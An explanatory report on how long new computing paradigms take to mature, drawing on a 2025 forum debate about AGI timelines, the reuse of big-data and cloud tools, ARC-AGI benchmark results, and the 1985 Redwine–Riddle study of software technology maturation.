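# How long new computing paradigms take to mature, and what the comparison with big data and the cloud shows about AI

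## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often have to ask, if a new method had to replace the ones behind today's AI, how many years it would take to go from its first working demonstration to mature use. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text. Some forecasters expect further work on these models to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about everything a human mind can do. Others think AGI needs a different approach that nobody has found yet or that exists only in a few obscure papers. To put a date on AGI, they need to estimate how quickly an unfamiliar idea can become a dependable technology.

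Forecasters cannot measure how long a method took to mature if it does not exist yet, so they look at existing technologies, including earlier AI methods and the systems that firms built for big data and cloud computing. These comparisons are easy to get wrong. A figure of "ten years" means little unless its author says which events mark the start and end of that period.

### Three intervals

A proof of concept is the first public demonstration that an idea works, usually a paper or a prototype. It may be slow, expensive and unreliable. Maturation time is the number of years from the proof of concept to a version that is dependable and ready for general use. Diffusion is the spread of an already usable technology among people and firms. Everett Rogers, in his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), treated it as a kind of communication, in which members of a social system pass a new idea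 along over time. The pace of diffusion therefore depends on how cautious the adopters are as well as on how good the technology is.

A review in the online law journal Jotwell uses a legal example to explain the three stages that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call invention, innovation and diffusion. A developer trains a new language model (invention), a company builds a legal research tool on it (innovation), and law firms adopt the tool en masse (diffusion). "Innovation" here includes making products, so it overlaps with maturation but doesn't match it exactly. The company might need two years to make its tool dependable, and the firms might need ten more to change how they work. A fair answer to how long the technology took could then be two years, counting only the tool's development, or twelve, counting the firms' changes as well.

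The intervals can also overlap. In *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, Pfleeger (1999) describes a six-phase model of how software technologies mature, from basic research to popularization. But she also notes that many teams were programming in Java while its standard was still changing. Companies often adopt a technology before it matures when they see a commercial advantage in doing so.

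Let *W* be the wait until the key idea appears, *M* the time it then takes to mature, and *D* the time that diffusion takes after maturity. A mature version arrives *W* + *M* years from now, and wide use arrives after about *W* + *M* + *D* years, or sooner if adopters start early. Histories of past technologies are mostly evidence about *M* and *D*. To date AGI, even a forecaster who is sure that new methods mature in ten years has to estimate when those ten years begin. *W* may already be zero, because the decisive paper may have appeared with few people noticing. Researchers can often identify a proof of concept only once they know what grew out of it.

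The finishing point is at least as hard to define, since authors set the bar for AGI at different heights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it broadly as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with adapted psychological tests in ten areas such as reasoning and memory. Bouchard (2025) is more demanding in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, the post that set off an October 2025 debate about the speed of new AI paradigms. Bouchard's AGI must learn from as few examples as a person does and match people in reliability, in handling novel problems and in producing original ideas. If humans get a task right 99.999% of the time, the machine must too. *AI Must Embrace Specialization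 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) would drop the term and rejects most existing definitions, partly on the ground that human cognition is not truly general.

These disagreements affect *M*. A new method might pass Hendrycks and colleagues' tests several years before it met Bouchard's condition on reliability, and the same history would then give two different maturation times.

### The technologies in the comparison

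A paradigm is a basic approach on which people build many systems. Pfleeger compares it to a style of cooking, in that French and Chinese cooks may own some of the same pans but go about a meal differently. One paradigm can contain another. Large language models are a paradigm within deep learning, so "a successor to language models" could mean another kind of deep learning or something outside deep learning. How much of today's equipment a successor could use depends heavily on which of these it is.

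**Big data** refers to collections of data so large, varied or fast-moving that one computer cannot handle them well, and to the methods for working with them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places the shift to big data at the point where the data require an organisation to spread storage and processing over a cluster of machines to keep costs down. Suppose a firm wants to count how often each word occurs in a billion web pages. A big-data system divides the pages among a thousand computers, has each one count the words in its share, and then adds up the partial counts. Moving data between machines is slow, so engineers try to run each count on the machine that already stores the text. They also have to plan for breakdowns, because a few of the thousand computers are likely to fail during a long job.

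**Cloud computing** means renting computers over a network instead of owning them. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five essential features. Customers can get computing power without dealing with the provider's staff, and they reach it over a network. The provider serves many customers from one shared pool of machines, lets each of them expand or shrink their share quickly, and meters what they use. Some customers rent a finished application, such as web-based email, and others rent a platform for their own programs. A third arrangement, infrastructure as a service, matters most for new AI methods. It gives customers basic processing, storage and networking, on which they can run any software. A researcher with an unusual idea can rent a hundred machines for a week to test it, and the provider doesn't need to know what the idea is. Big data and the cloud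 often go together, but a firm can process big data on its own machines, and many cloud customers have only small amounts of data.

A program usually needs particular versions of other software, so it may run on its author's laptop but fail on a colleague's. **Containers** solve this problem. *What is a container?*, a beginner's guide from Docker, the company behind the best-known container software, explains that packaging a program with everything it needs lets it run the same way on every machine that has Docker. The package, called an image, never changes after it is built. A container is a running copy of the image, with its own set of files and isolated from the other programs on the machine. An older technique, the virtual machine, isolates programs by imitating a whole computer, including its operating system. Containers instead share the core of the host machine's operating system,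 so they start in about a second and many of them fit on one computer.

**Kubernetes** is free software for managing an organisation's containers, which can run to thousands across hundreds of machines. An engineer states how much processing power and memory each container needs and how many copies should be running. Kubernetes then places the containers on suitable machines, restarts those that fail, and adds or removes copies as demand changes. According to Kubernetes' *Overview*, any application that can run in a container should run on Kubernetes.

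**Deep learning** is the approach behind nearly all of today's leading AI. People write a procedure by which a neural network learns from examples, rather than writing the instructions themselves as in ordinary programming. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, data become more abstract as they pass through successive layers, so the first layers of an image network may pick out edges and later ones faces. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. After many such adjustments, the network can handle examples that were not in its training data.

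A **large language model (LLM)** is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It learns mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most LLMs use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the preceding text. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Training at this scale needs software that divides the work among many machines and synchronises them, which is one area where tools from big data and the cloud might plausibly help.

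### Reference classes and censoring

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case at hand. Someone who wants to know how long a bridge will take to build could look at all bridges, at suspension bridges, or at suspension bridges in the same country. The averages will differ, and no calculation can determine which one to use. For a successor to LLMs, the class could be all software technologies, all AI methods, or only AI methods that attracted heavy investment. The cases in the narrower classes resemble the new one more closely, but there are so few of them that one unusual case can move the average by years.

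Even a well-chosen class can mislead because of censoring, the distortion that arises when some cases are unfinished at the time of counting. Suppose ten methods had their proof of concept in the same year. Ten years later, four have matured, after 3, 4, 5 and 8 years, and six have not. The average of the finished cases is 5 years. But each of the other six will take more than 10 years, so the average of all ten is more than (20 + 60) / 10 = 8 years, and the median is above 10. If some of the six never mature, the average of all ten does not exist, and the forecaster has to ask instead what share of methods mature within a given time. A list of famous technologies has this problem in an extreme form, because it leaves out the unfinished cases altogether.

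### Two analogies and two kinds of infrastructure

People use past technologies to argue about AI in two ways that are easy to confuse. The elapsed-time analogy is the argument that a new technology will take about *N* years to mature because an earlier one did. The tool-reuse analogy is the argument that today's tools will speed up the next technology because tools built for one purpose sped up a later technology in the past. Both names were coined for this report.

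The elapsed-time analogy gives a number of years, *N*, but that estimate depends on the two technologies being similar. If the earlier one matured slowly for reasons that do not apply to the new one, such as a lack of money or fast chips, then *N* is the wrong number. The tool-reuse analogy implies only that the new technology will mature faster with the inherited tools than it would without them, not how much faster. Saving two years matters much more if the technology would otherwise have taken four years to mature than if it would have taken thirty.

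Big data and the cloud can be used in either argument. A forecaster can ask how long they took to mature, or how much time the tools they left behind saved AI researchers. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because the cloud could have matured slowly and still have saved AI researchers a lot of time.

Whether tools carry over depends on what they were built for. General-purpose infrastructure is hardware and software that serve almost any computation, such as rented servers and containers. Method-specific infrastructure, such as chips and code libraries for neural networks, is tuned to one family of methods. These labels are also used for convenience and are not established terms, though in the 2025 debate Bouchard made a similar distinction between Docker containers and PyTorch, a widely used code library for deep learning.

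Chip designers face the same choice between breadth and speed. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (USCC, 2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission prepared for Congress, describes the central processing unit (CPU) found in every ordinary computer as the general-purpose chip. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) mainly multiplies large grids of numbers, and this narrower focus lets it train and run AI models faster and more efficiently. Many tools fall between these two, including the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed the GPU to draw images, and it now trains neural networks because both jobs consist of many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time.

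So a technology can be more or less method-specific, depending partly on which method comes next. If the successor to LLMs also multiplies large grids of numbers, TPUs will suit it well, whatever Google built them for. If it instead works through long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, TPUs may be of little use, while the containers and rented CPUs would still be useful.

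## The 2025 debate in which the big-data and cloud comparison was made

The comparison between big-data tools and today's AI tools comes from a comment thread. On 16 October 2025, Bouchard published her post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose members try to work out how to do the most good. She noted that many of them expected AGI within two to seven years. Most of the post argues that LLMs will not become AGI because they do well on tests by memorising, do badly at paid work, and gain less and less from being made bigger. Near the end, she wrote that a better paradigm would appear eventually, though nobody could say when. Even if someone found it soon, she thought it "extremely unlikely" to get from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

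She supported that sentence with one argument about computing power. A common estimate puts the human brain at about one exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second, roughly what each of the world's three fastest supercomputers can do. If AGI needs that much, a large company could afford it for a product, but most researchers could not get such a machine to test an unproven idea, so progress on the idea would be slow. The argument depends on the brain estimate, and Bouchard said such estimates vary enormously.

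### Seven years of language models

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied about four hours later. He asked Bouchard to imagine someone in 2018 describing a paradigm that consisted of little more than a paper or two. Within seven years, this person says, people will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. AI in 2018 cannot pass an eighth-grade science test, but the new systems will pass doctoral qualifying exams and solve unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. All of that happened with LLMs. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

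1. In 2018, a sensible person would have called the next seven years of LLM progress extremely unlikely.
2. That progress took place.
3. So a sense that something in AI cannot happen in seven years is a poor guide, and forecasters should allow a wide range of times for the next paradigm.

In brackets, Byrnes added that LLM history probably understates how fast a new paradigm could develop, because researchers now have far more computing power than in 2018, better software, and many more experts at dividing work among machines. The remark about software is an analogy about reusing tools, which is separate from the elapsed-time analogy with the seven years of LLMs. The big-data comparison grew out of the software remark.

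Bouchard argued that the LLM example doesn't show that seven years are enough to reach AGI, whether or not LLMs lead to it. If they do, the whole process will take nine to fourteen years, because seven years have already passed without AGI and the people who expect it from LLMs think it will take another two to seven. If they don't, their history shows only that a lot can happen in seven years.

She was right that the example contains no case of a paradigm reaching AGI in seven years. LLMs had not reached AGI, so in statistical terms they are a censored case. But Byrnes also thought that LLMs would never become AGI, and he was using them only to show that confident intuitions about seven-year spans can fail. He chose one spectacular failure, however, and Bouchard's post listed failures in the other direction, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would take over radiology by 2021.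 Together, the examples favour a wide range of times rather than only short ones.

### The burden of proof

On 17 October Byrnes and Bouchard argued about who had the burden of proof. Byrnes distinguished two claims about the chance that a new paradigm would go from obscure papers to AGI in seven years or less. The "strong claim" is that this chance is below 10%, and the "weak claim" is that it is below 90%. He accepted the weak claim and found the strong one implausible. He thought Bouchard's post depended on the strong claim but her dilemma supported only the weak one, because it showed that a fast path was unproven, not that it was improbable.

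Bouchard denied that she had retreated. She said she was explaining why the analogy had not persuaded her, and cited the physicist David Deutsch's point that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it. Byrnes replied that if nobody can know how long a paradigm will take, nobody has grounds for putting the chance below 10%. He would start at about 50-50, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

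Byrnes was right that ignorance of how long something takes cannot make anyone 90% sure that it takes more than seven years. But his own 50-50 starting point has a similar problem. Some things in AI also take less than three years and others more, and the same is true of twenty years. A forecaster who answered 50-50 for both three and twenty years would give no probability to anything between them. To justify choosing seven years, Byrnes would have needed a set of past cases with AGI, or something comparably hard, as the endpoint. He had one case, with an easier endpoint, and he presented the 50-50 figure as a loose guess.

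Bouchard accepted that Byrnes's complaint was reasonable. She wrote that her view was "just an intuition from observing progress in AI", and she now took his LLM example as an attempt to convey his own intuition. She offered an alternative figure of 41 years for deep learning, but warned that any such figure depends on the start and end points chosen. She later added the timelines that two prominent researchers had given for their own programmes. She also thought that whoever had written the decisive paper probably couldn't get funding to pursue it.

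An intuition formed over years of watching a field provides some evidence, but it is hard to check because nobody can list the cases behind it or see how they were weighted. It is also a weak basis for probabilities as extreme as the ones in dispute.

### The comparison with big data and the cloud

The discussion of tools resumed on 19 October, when Bouchard pointed out that PyTorch had already been public in 2018. Byrnes explained that he meant the tools had improved since then. He was referring to free software for every part of large-scale training, including containers, programs that spread training across machines, and dashboards for monitoring it. He added that he was not a practitioner.

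A commenter called titotal objected. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers have tuned many of today's AI tools to today's methods.
2. The debate is about a future in which today's methods fall short and something else replaces them.
3. So only some of the tools will carry over, and the new method will probably run into bottlenecks of its own.

As an analogy, titotal imagined someone in 2020 concluding that handling the big data needed for LLMs should be instantaneous, because so much optimisation and computing power had gone into Google searches.

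Byrnes agreed that some tools would be useless to a successor, but said the rest would still let researchers work faster. He noted that people already use JAX, a code library popular in deep learning, for calculations unrelated to deep learning. He also drew the opposite lesson from titotal's example of big data and the cloud. When these were new and fashionable, in about 2010–2015, people built many storage formats and software tools for them. Byrnes thought this work had helped when deep learning took off, and later with LLMs, and he named Docker and Kubernetes as good examples. He was not sure how different history would have been without it, but he put the effect at "more than zero".

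With the unstated steps filled in, Byrnes's argument looks like this:

1. Around 2010–2015, engineers built tools for big data and the cloud.
2. Deep-learning researchers later used some of those tools, and would have progressed more slowly without them.
3. So tools from one wave of computing can speed up a later one.
4. Some of today's AI tools will likewise suit the next paradigm.
5. So the next paradigm will mature sooner than it would have without them.

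The historical comparison covers the first three steps. The second is a claim about what would have happened without Docker and Kubernetes, and Byrnes supported it with examples but no measurements. The fourth is a prediction about a method that nobody can yet describe, and it's the step that titotal's objection challenges.

The Google analogy is a weaker objection than titotal intended. It counts against the idea that old tools make new work instantaneous, but Byrnes claimed only that they make it faster. But Byrnes's reply did not address the new bottlenecks. The time saved by inherited tools depends on how much of the work is engineering. Suppose a method would take ten years to mature without them, with eight years spent finding out how to make the idea work and two on engineering. Tools that halve the engineering time would save one year. If engineering took eight of the ten years, they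 would save four. Nobody in the thread tried to estimate the proportions.

Thirteen minutes after Byrnes's reply, Bouchard distinguished containers from PyTorch. She agreed that containers and rented virtual machines could help with applications that nobody can foresee, but found it "much more dubious" that PyTorch would help with ideas outside deep learning. She said she didn't know whether it would help with ideas within deep learning but outside the mainstream. That uncertainty matters because a successor to LLMs could easily be another kind of neural network.

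None of this contains a figure for elapsed time. Byrnes remembered the tools as being new in 2010–2015, but he did not name a proof of concept for big data or the cloud, or a date by which either had matured. His remark therefore cannot support a claim that AI's next paradigm will take as long as they did. Like any tool-reuse analogy, it is evidence only that inherited tools save some time, and it cannot show whether maturation takes more or less than seven years.

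It is also weaker support than it seems for Byrnes's original remark that a new paradigm could develop faster than LLMs did. If big-data tools sped up LLMs, the seven years of LLM progress already include the time those tools saved. The next paradigm would develop faster for this reason only if the tools it inherited saved more time than the tools LLMs inherited. That depends on how much better today's tools are than those of 2018, and on how well they fit the new method. The usefulness of Docker and Kubernetes to deep learning doesn't settle either question.

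### How far apart the two sides were

By 21 October the disagreement had narrowed. Byrnes explained that he had taken "extremely unlikely" to mean a chance below 0.1%, and that he would not have replied if Bouchard had written "below 20%". She answered the next day that she had never given a number for a new paradigm reaching AGI in seven years. Her figure of significantly less than 0.1% was for AGI arriving within seven years by any route. She had used "extremely unlikely" for both claims, and she granted that his reading was understandable.

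She was also right that the second probability does not follow from the first, because the link between them depends on whether the right idea already exists. But her estimate limits what she can consistently believe. Let *q* be the chance that the decisive paper had only just appeared when she wrote, and *p* the chance that such a paper leads to AGI within seven years. AGI within seven years is at least as likely as *q* × *p*, so this product must stay below 0.1%. If *q* is 10%, *p* must be below 1%, and if *q* is 1%, *p* must be below 10%. Bouchard called the chance that the right paradigm had already been conceived "basically unknowable", which makes it hard to see how she could be so sure about the product. She nonetheless repeated the estimate in November in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025), putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly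 less than 1 in 1,000.

The two sides had also been measuring from different starting points. On 21 October Byrnes wrote that he and Bouchard both thought a research programme needs far more than seven years to get from its *first* obscure paper to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He disputed that it needs that long from its *last* obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive for anyone to ignore. He suggested that the right paradigm might already be ten years old, with much of its development done out of sight. Bouchard replied, roughly, that this was possible but nobody knew.

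This concession matters more than the argument over percentages because Bouchard was writing about the time from "conception" to AGI. If conception means the first paper, Byrnes had more or less agreed with her. His view still counts against a forecast that AGI is far off, because the early years may already have passed. A history that measures each earlier technology's development from its first prototype would therefore test her claim but not his.

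Commenters also disagreed about which endpoint mattered. Bouchard wrote that only a system that met her definition of AGI could plausibly automate all human labour. NunoSempere replied that a system could automate all labour even if it needed more examples than a person does. On that view, a new paradigm could have most of the consequences people care about some years before it met Bouchard's definition.

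### The test scores since October 2025

Byrnes had mentioned that nobody talks any more about the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Bouchard replied that a rigorous judge could set the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which people solved about 100% of the time and the best AI systems less than 30% of the time. These scores are the only evidence in the exchange that can be checked directly against later results.

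Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) designed the puzzles to need very little prior knowledge, and reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025.

Bouchard's figure of 100% for people was too high. It means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. Chollet and colleagues also reported that testers solved only 66% of the test grids they attempted. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, puts the average at 53% or lower for the set of puzzles used to rank AI models. Five months before the debate, Bouchard (2025) had herself given the average person 60% in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

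AI systems closed the gap quickly. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the puzzles, reported in December that the best commercial model scored 37.6%, and that a system using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to repeatedly check and revise its answers reached 54%. The LessWrong essay mentions a later score of 85% and predicts that no AI system will ever exceed 95%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at 50 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

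Some of the rise may reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model correctly used the puzzles' colour numbering without being told it, which suggests that similar puzzles were in its training data. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that there is some risk of the ranking puzzles leaking, because testers have to send them to the companies' servers.

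Familiarity is a poorer explanation for the results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of new games that come without instructions. In a footnote to her post, Bouchard had proposed almost this test, suggesting that LLMs would fail at a video game they had never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing its memory, and 62.7% with a simpler standard set-up. In a run with OpenAI's system, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The number of moves measures how much experience the model needs to learn, which was central to Bouchard's definition of AGI. ARC Prize still does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

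These results count heavily against the post's claim that LLMs cannot handle unfamiliar problems. They also make it less likely that AGI will need a successor to LLMs. But the sentence Byrnes attacked was about what happens if AGI does need a successor. We can't tell from an LLM's high score how long a method with different mathematics, and perhaps different hardware, would take to become dependable.

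The scores do bear indirectly on that question, because Bouchard's estimate rested on her sense of how fast AI progresses, and a rise from 3% to 95.8% in eighteen months is a reason to revise it. It is also unclear what counts as a new paradigm. ARC Prize considers "reasoning systems", which work through a problem at length before answering, to be an advance on a par with the invention of LLMs. If they are a separate paradigm, it took about two years to go from its arrival in 2024 to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2. However, reasoning systems are built on LLMs, so their developers could start with trained models and with chips and code that already suited them, while developers of a successor from outside deep learning would have much less to build on.

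## Studies that measured how long earlier technologies took

Bouchard and Byrnes did not use a list of past cases in their argument about the seven-year figure. Researchers have compiled several such lists, including one from 1985 that software engineers still cite and that includes the AI of its day.

### Fourteen software technologies

In the early 1980s, the US Department of Defense worried that new software methods were arriving too slowly to keep up with the size and complexity of its systems. Samuel Redwine, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and William Riddle, of the company Software Design and Analysis, studied how long a new idea took to become commonplace and what might speed it up. In *Software Technology Maturation* (1985), they drew on case histories by experts in each technology and recorded the year the technology reached each of a series of milestones.

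The technologies were a mixed bag. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes four groups:

- broad areas of work, namely compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a machine), formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), software metrics, the principles of software engineering, and knowledge-based systems, which were AI programs that applied rules collected from human experts
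- ideas about how to write programs, namely structured programming, which builds a program from a few simple patterns, and abstract data types, which hide the way data are stored behind a fixed set of operations
- rules and methods for running projects, including an Air Force regulation on acquiring software, a Defense Department development standard and the Navy's Software Cost Reduction method
- packages that combine several technologies, such as the operating system Unix, the programming environment Smalltalk-80, a method for writing requirements called SREM, and models for estimating what software will cost

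Accounts of the study give different numbers of cases. Locklear gives both 17 and 14. Pfleeger lists 17, but three of her entries, such as "automated software environments", look like headings for the entries near them. Without those three, her list matches the 14 technologies whose progress Locklear reports, so the study probably had 14 cases.

To compare such different technologies, Redwine and Riddle divided the life of each into six phases. The table combines Locklear's descriptions of the phases with those in Shaw and Clements's *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (2006).

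| Phase | What people do | What marks the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Investigate ideas and frame the main questions | A key idea, or a clear statement of the problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Circulate ideas informally and solve parts of the problem | A paper or demonstration that presents a clear solution |
| 3. Development and extension | Try the technology out and generalise the approach | A usable version |
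| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | Apply it to real problems, stabilise it and write training materials | Use by people outside the group that developed it |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | Do the same work in a wider community | Substantial evidence that it is valuable and widely applicable |
| 6. Popularization | Sell supported, production-quality versions | No end point, but milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

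A researcher named Scaffidi later applied this scale to the spreadsheet. According to Locklear, Scaffidi counted Richard Mattessich's invention of a spreadsheet for budgeting as basic research. The first spreadsheet for ordinary customers, which the company Software Arts created in 1979, was the usable version that phase 4 requires. As evidence that the technology had spread, Scaffidi used a statistic from 1989, when 10% of Americans who used a computer at work also used a spreadsheet.

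Ten per cent is far below the 40% milestone, but whether that matters depends on who counts as the community. Pfleeger argues that the percentages should refer to the people a technology suits rather than to everyone in the field. Many office workers in 1989, for example, had no use for a spreadsheet. But she admits that this audience is often hard to identify. The last phase is therefore the least precise part of the scale, and careful historians could date it years apart.

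### What the 17 years measure

Redwine and Riddle concluded that a software technology takes about 15 to 20 years to mature. The cases they studied took 17 years on average, ranging from 11 to 23. Once a technology had been developed, it took another 7.5 years on average to become widely available.

These figures are hard to interpret, partly because sources describe the end point differently. Locklear describes it as widespread use. Pfleeger, who quotes the original conclusion, gives it as the point at which a technology *can* be popularized and spread to the technical community at large, which is roughly where phase 6 begins. Locklear's own dates fit Pfleeger's version, since the year she gives for each fully mature technology is the year it reached phase 6. On this reading, the time needed to win over 40% or 70% of the community would be in addition to the 17 years.

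The starting point of the count is less certain. Pfleeger's article and Shaw's *What makes good research in software engineering?* both count from concept formulation, the second phase. Locklear starts the 23-year case at basic research, although elsewhere she describes the comparison between technologies as running from concept formulation. Pfleeger's 1998 slides, *Making change*, have only the phrase "from idea", which could mean either phase. Concept formulation looks like the better reading, because two experienced researchers give it independently of Locklear and she partly agrees with them. If they are wrong, the 17 years include some basic research.

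Subtracting 7.5 from 17 leaves about 9.5 years before there was a developed technology to make widely available. The subtraction is rough, because the two averages may not cover the same cases, but it suggests that the slow adoption people complain about was less than half of the delay. Locklear also gives figures for phase 4, in which the developers use their own technology on real problems. This phase took at least 3 years, and its average was between 3.8 and 5 years. If the 7.5 years began with that phase, between 2.5 and 3.7 of them remained for trials by outsiders.

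A forecaster of AI needs the time from proof of concept to maturity, and the average for this study must lie between 7.5 and 17 years. A proof of concept corresponds most closely to the end of phase 2, when somebody presents a clear solution in a paper or a demonstration. Counting from there leaves out the concept-formulation phase, which is part of the 17 years, but includes the development work that comes before the 7.5 years begin. The published averages don't allow a more exact estimate.

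In the 2025 debate, Bouchard counted from the conception of an idea, and by that measure even the fastest technology in the study took 11 years. Byrnes counted from the last obscure paper, which perhaps corresponds to the first usable version in the study. From that point, the technologies took 7.5 years on average, which is close to his seven. However, none of them had an endpoint as hard as AGI.

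Riddle's *The Magic Number Eighteen Plus or Minus Three* (1984) reported a pilot study in which three programming environments had taken about 18 years to mature, compared with a guess of 15. This is close to the 1985 average of 17, but it may not be independent evidence, because the 1985 list includes three entries that seem to be software environments (Unix, Smalltalk-80 and SREM), and some or all of them could be the same cases.

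### Later technologies on the same scale

A better check is to apply the phases to a technology outside the original sample. Shaw and Clements did this for software architecture, the study of how to divide a large program into parts and connect them. They concluded that the field had gone through the whole model "pretty much right on schedule".

They date basic research to 1985–1993, concept formulation to 1992–1996, and the start of popularization to 2000. Popularization therefore began 15 years after basic research did, which fits the schedule of 15 to 20 years. But that schedule probably runs from concept formulation, and Shaw herself describes it that way. Counted from concept formulation, the interval is only 8 years, which is shorter than in any case in the 1985 study.

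Shaw and Clements leave out foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s, and including it could give a much longer figure. In 1974 the computer scientist David Parnas pointed out that a software system has many structures, which serve different engineering purposes, and that it makes little sense to single one out. Software architects made this idea a regular part of their practice in the 1990s. Counting from 1974 would give 26 years.

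So a single history with undisputed dates gives 8, 15 or 26 years. Shaw and Clements acknowledge that the phases overlap, that different parts of the field moved at different speeds, and that publication dates lag behind the work. They also knew the model's prediction before they drew their timeline, and both had helped build the field whose success they were describing. Their evidence that the field was established was mostly institutional, such as standards, university courses, more than 50 books and the job title "software architect". This evidence shows that the field was popular, but it doesn't include a count of the programmers who used its methods.

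The figure of 15 to 20 years has been influential for four decades, but few other researchers have tested the model behind it. Locklear found 92 publications that cite the 1985 study and evaluated 76 of them. Of these, 63 agreed with it and 12 did not. Only ten applied the phases to another technology, and five of those were about software architecture or a branch of it. The other publications that agreed with the study mentioned its finding in passing or used it to make some other point.

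### The cases that had not finished

The 1985 study also has a fairly serious censoring problem. By Locklear's account, only six of the 14 technologies had reached popularization: compiler construction and the Air Force regulation in 1975, structured programming in 1976, Unix in 1982, and Smalltalk-80 and software engineering in 1983. Five more were in phase 5, including formal verification and abstract data types. Knowledge-based systems were in phase 4, and software metrics and the Defense Department standard were still in phase 3.

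Neither Locklear nor Pfleeger explains how the 17-year average accounts for the other eight technologies. If it covers only technologies that had matured, it leaves out more than half of the sample, probably including the slowest ones.

Knowledge-based systems are the only AI method among the eight technologies. Historians usually treat DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds, as the first expert system, and researchers at Stanford started work on it in 1965. If the count begins then, 20 years had passed by 1985, and the rest of phase 4 and all of phase 5 still had to be completed before popularization could begin. If these took more than three years, knowledge-based systems would have been slower than the slowest case in the published range. A forecaster who applies the 17-year average to AI may therefore be using a figure that excludes knowledge-based systems.

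An unfinished case is stronger evidence of slow progress when the technology is older. A technology that was four years old in 1985 could hardly have finished by then, so the fact that it was unfinished is almost no evidence about its speed. An unfinished technology that was twenty years old is much more informative, but a count of unfinished cases would treat the two alike. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard statistical technique, avoids this problem by using, at each age, only the cases that researchers were still able to observe at that age.

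Four hypothetical technologies show how this works. *A* matured after 11 years and *B* after 17. When the study ended, *C* had been developing for 12 years and *D* for 20, and neither had matured.

1. At 11 years, all four are under observation and one of them matures. The estimated share still immature is 3/4.
2. At 12 years, *C* drops out, because nobody knows what happened to it afterwards. It has done its job by counting as a case that took longer than 11 years.
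3. At 17 years, only *B* and *D* remain under observation, and *B* matures. The share still immature falls by half, to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

The two finished cases average 14 years. The method estimates a median of 17 years, the first age at which at least half of the technologies have matured, with 3/8 still immature after that. These estimates are very uncertain because there are only four cases, but they use the information from *C* and *D*, which the average of 14 leaves out.

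The method assumes that cases which drop out of observation would have matured at about the same rate as the others. It also needs a sample that includes failures. Pfleeger mentions companies that bought computer-aided software engineering tools which later vanished from the market, and companies that trained their staff in methods which nobody then used properly. Technologies like these may never mature. All 14 technologies in the 1985 study were important enough for experts to write their histories, so the sample is little help in estimating the chance that a new idea matures at all.

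Redwine and Riddle did not intend their average as a forecast. According to Locklear, they acknowledged that they had too few cases to establish a normal history, and considered it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. Their results support this caution, since even among the cases they could time, the slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest. Later writers have nonetheless used their work to draw analogies based on elapsed time.

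Pfleeger thought that new technologies needed to mature faster, because a decade or two was too long for the market. She noted that in 1997 half of Hewlett-Packard's revenue came from products less than two years old. But the age of a product is a poor guide to the age of the ideas in it. A printer that went on sale in 1996 may depend on research from the 1970s, and Pfleeger acknowledged that not all of the new products involved new technology. Companies can release new versions every year while the underlying methods still take fifteen years to mature, so the Hewlett-Packard figure doesn't show that the pace has picked up since 1985.

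### What sped technologies up or slowed them down

The reasons behind the averages may be more useful for forecasting than the averages themselves. Locklear reports that the four groups of technologies matured in different ways. Broad areas matured slowly, partly because they could not advance until particular pieces of them existed. Ideas such as structured programming matured fairly quickly, but most programmers needed a specific technique, and often a tool, before they could use them. The rules for running projects had to come after the technology they governed. Packages such as Unix spent a long time in phases 4 and 5, probably because somebody had to build whatever connected the pieces.

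A new AI paradigm could resemble more than one of these. The central idea might fit in a single paper and convince specialists within a year or two. A dependable system built on it would be closer to a package, with data, hardware and software that all have to work together. People who watch the same field may disagree so much about its speed partly because some are following the idea while others are following the package.

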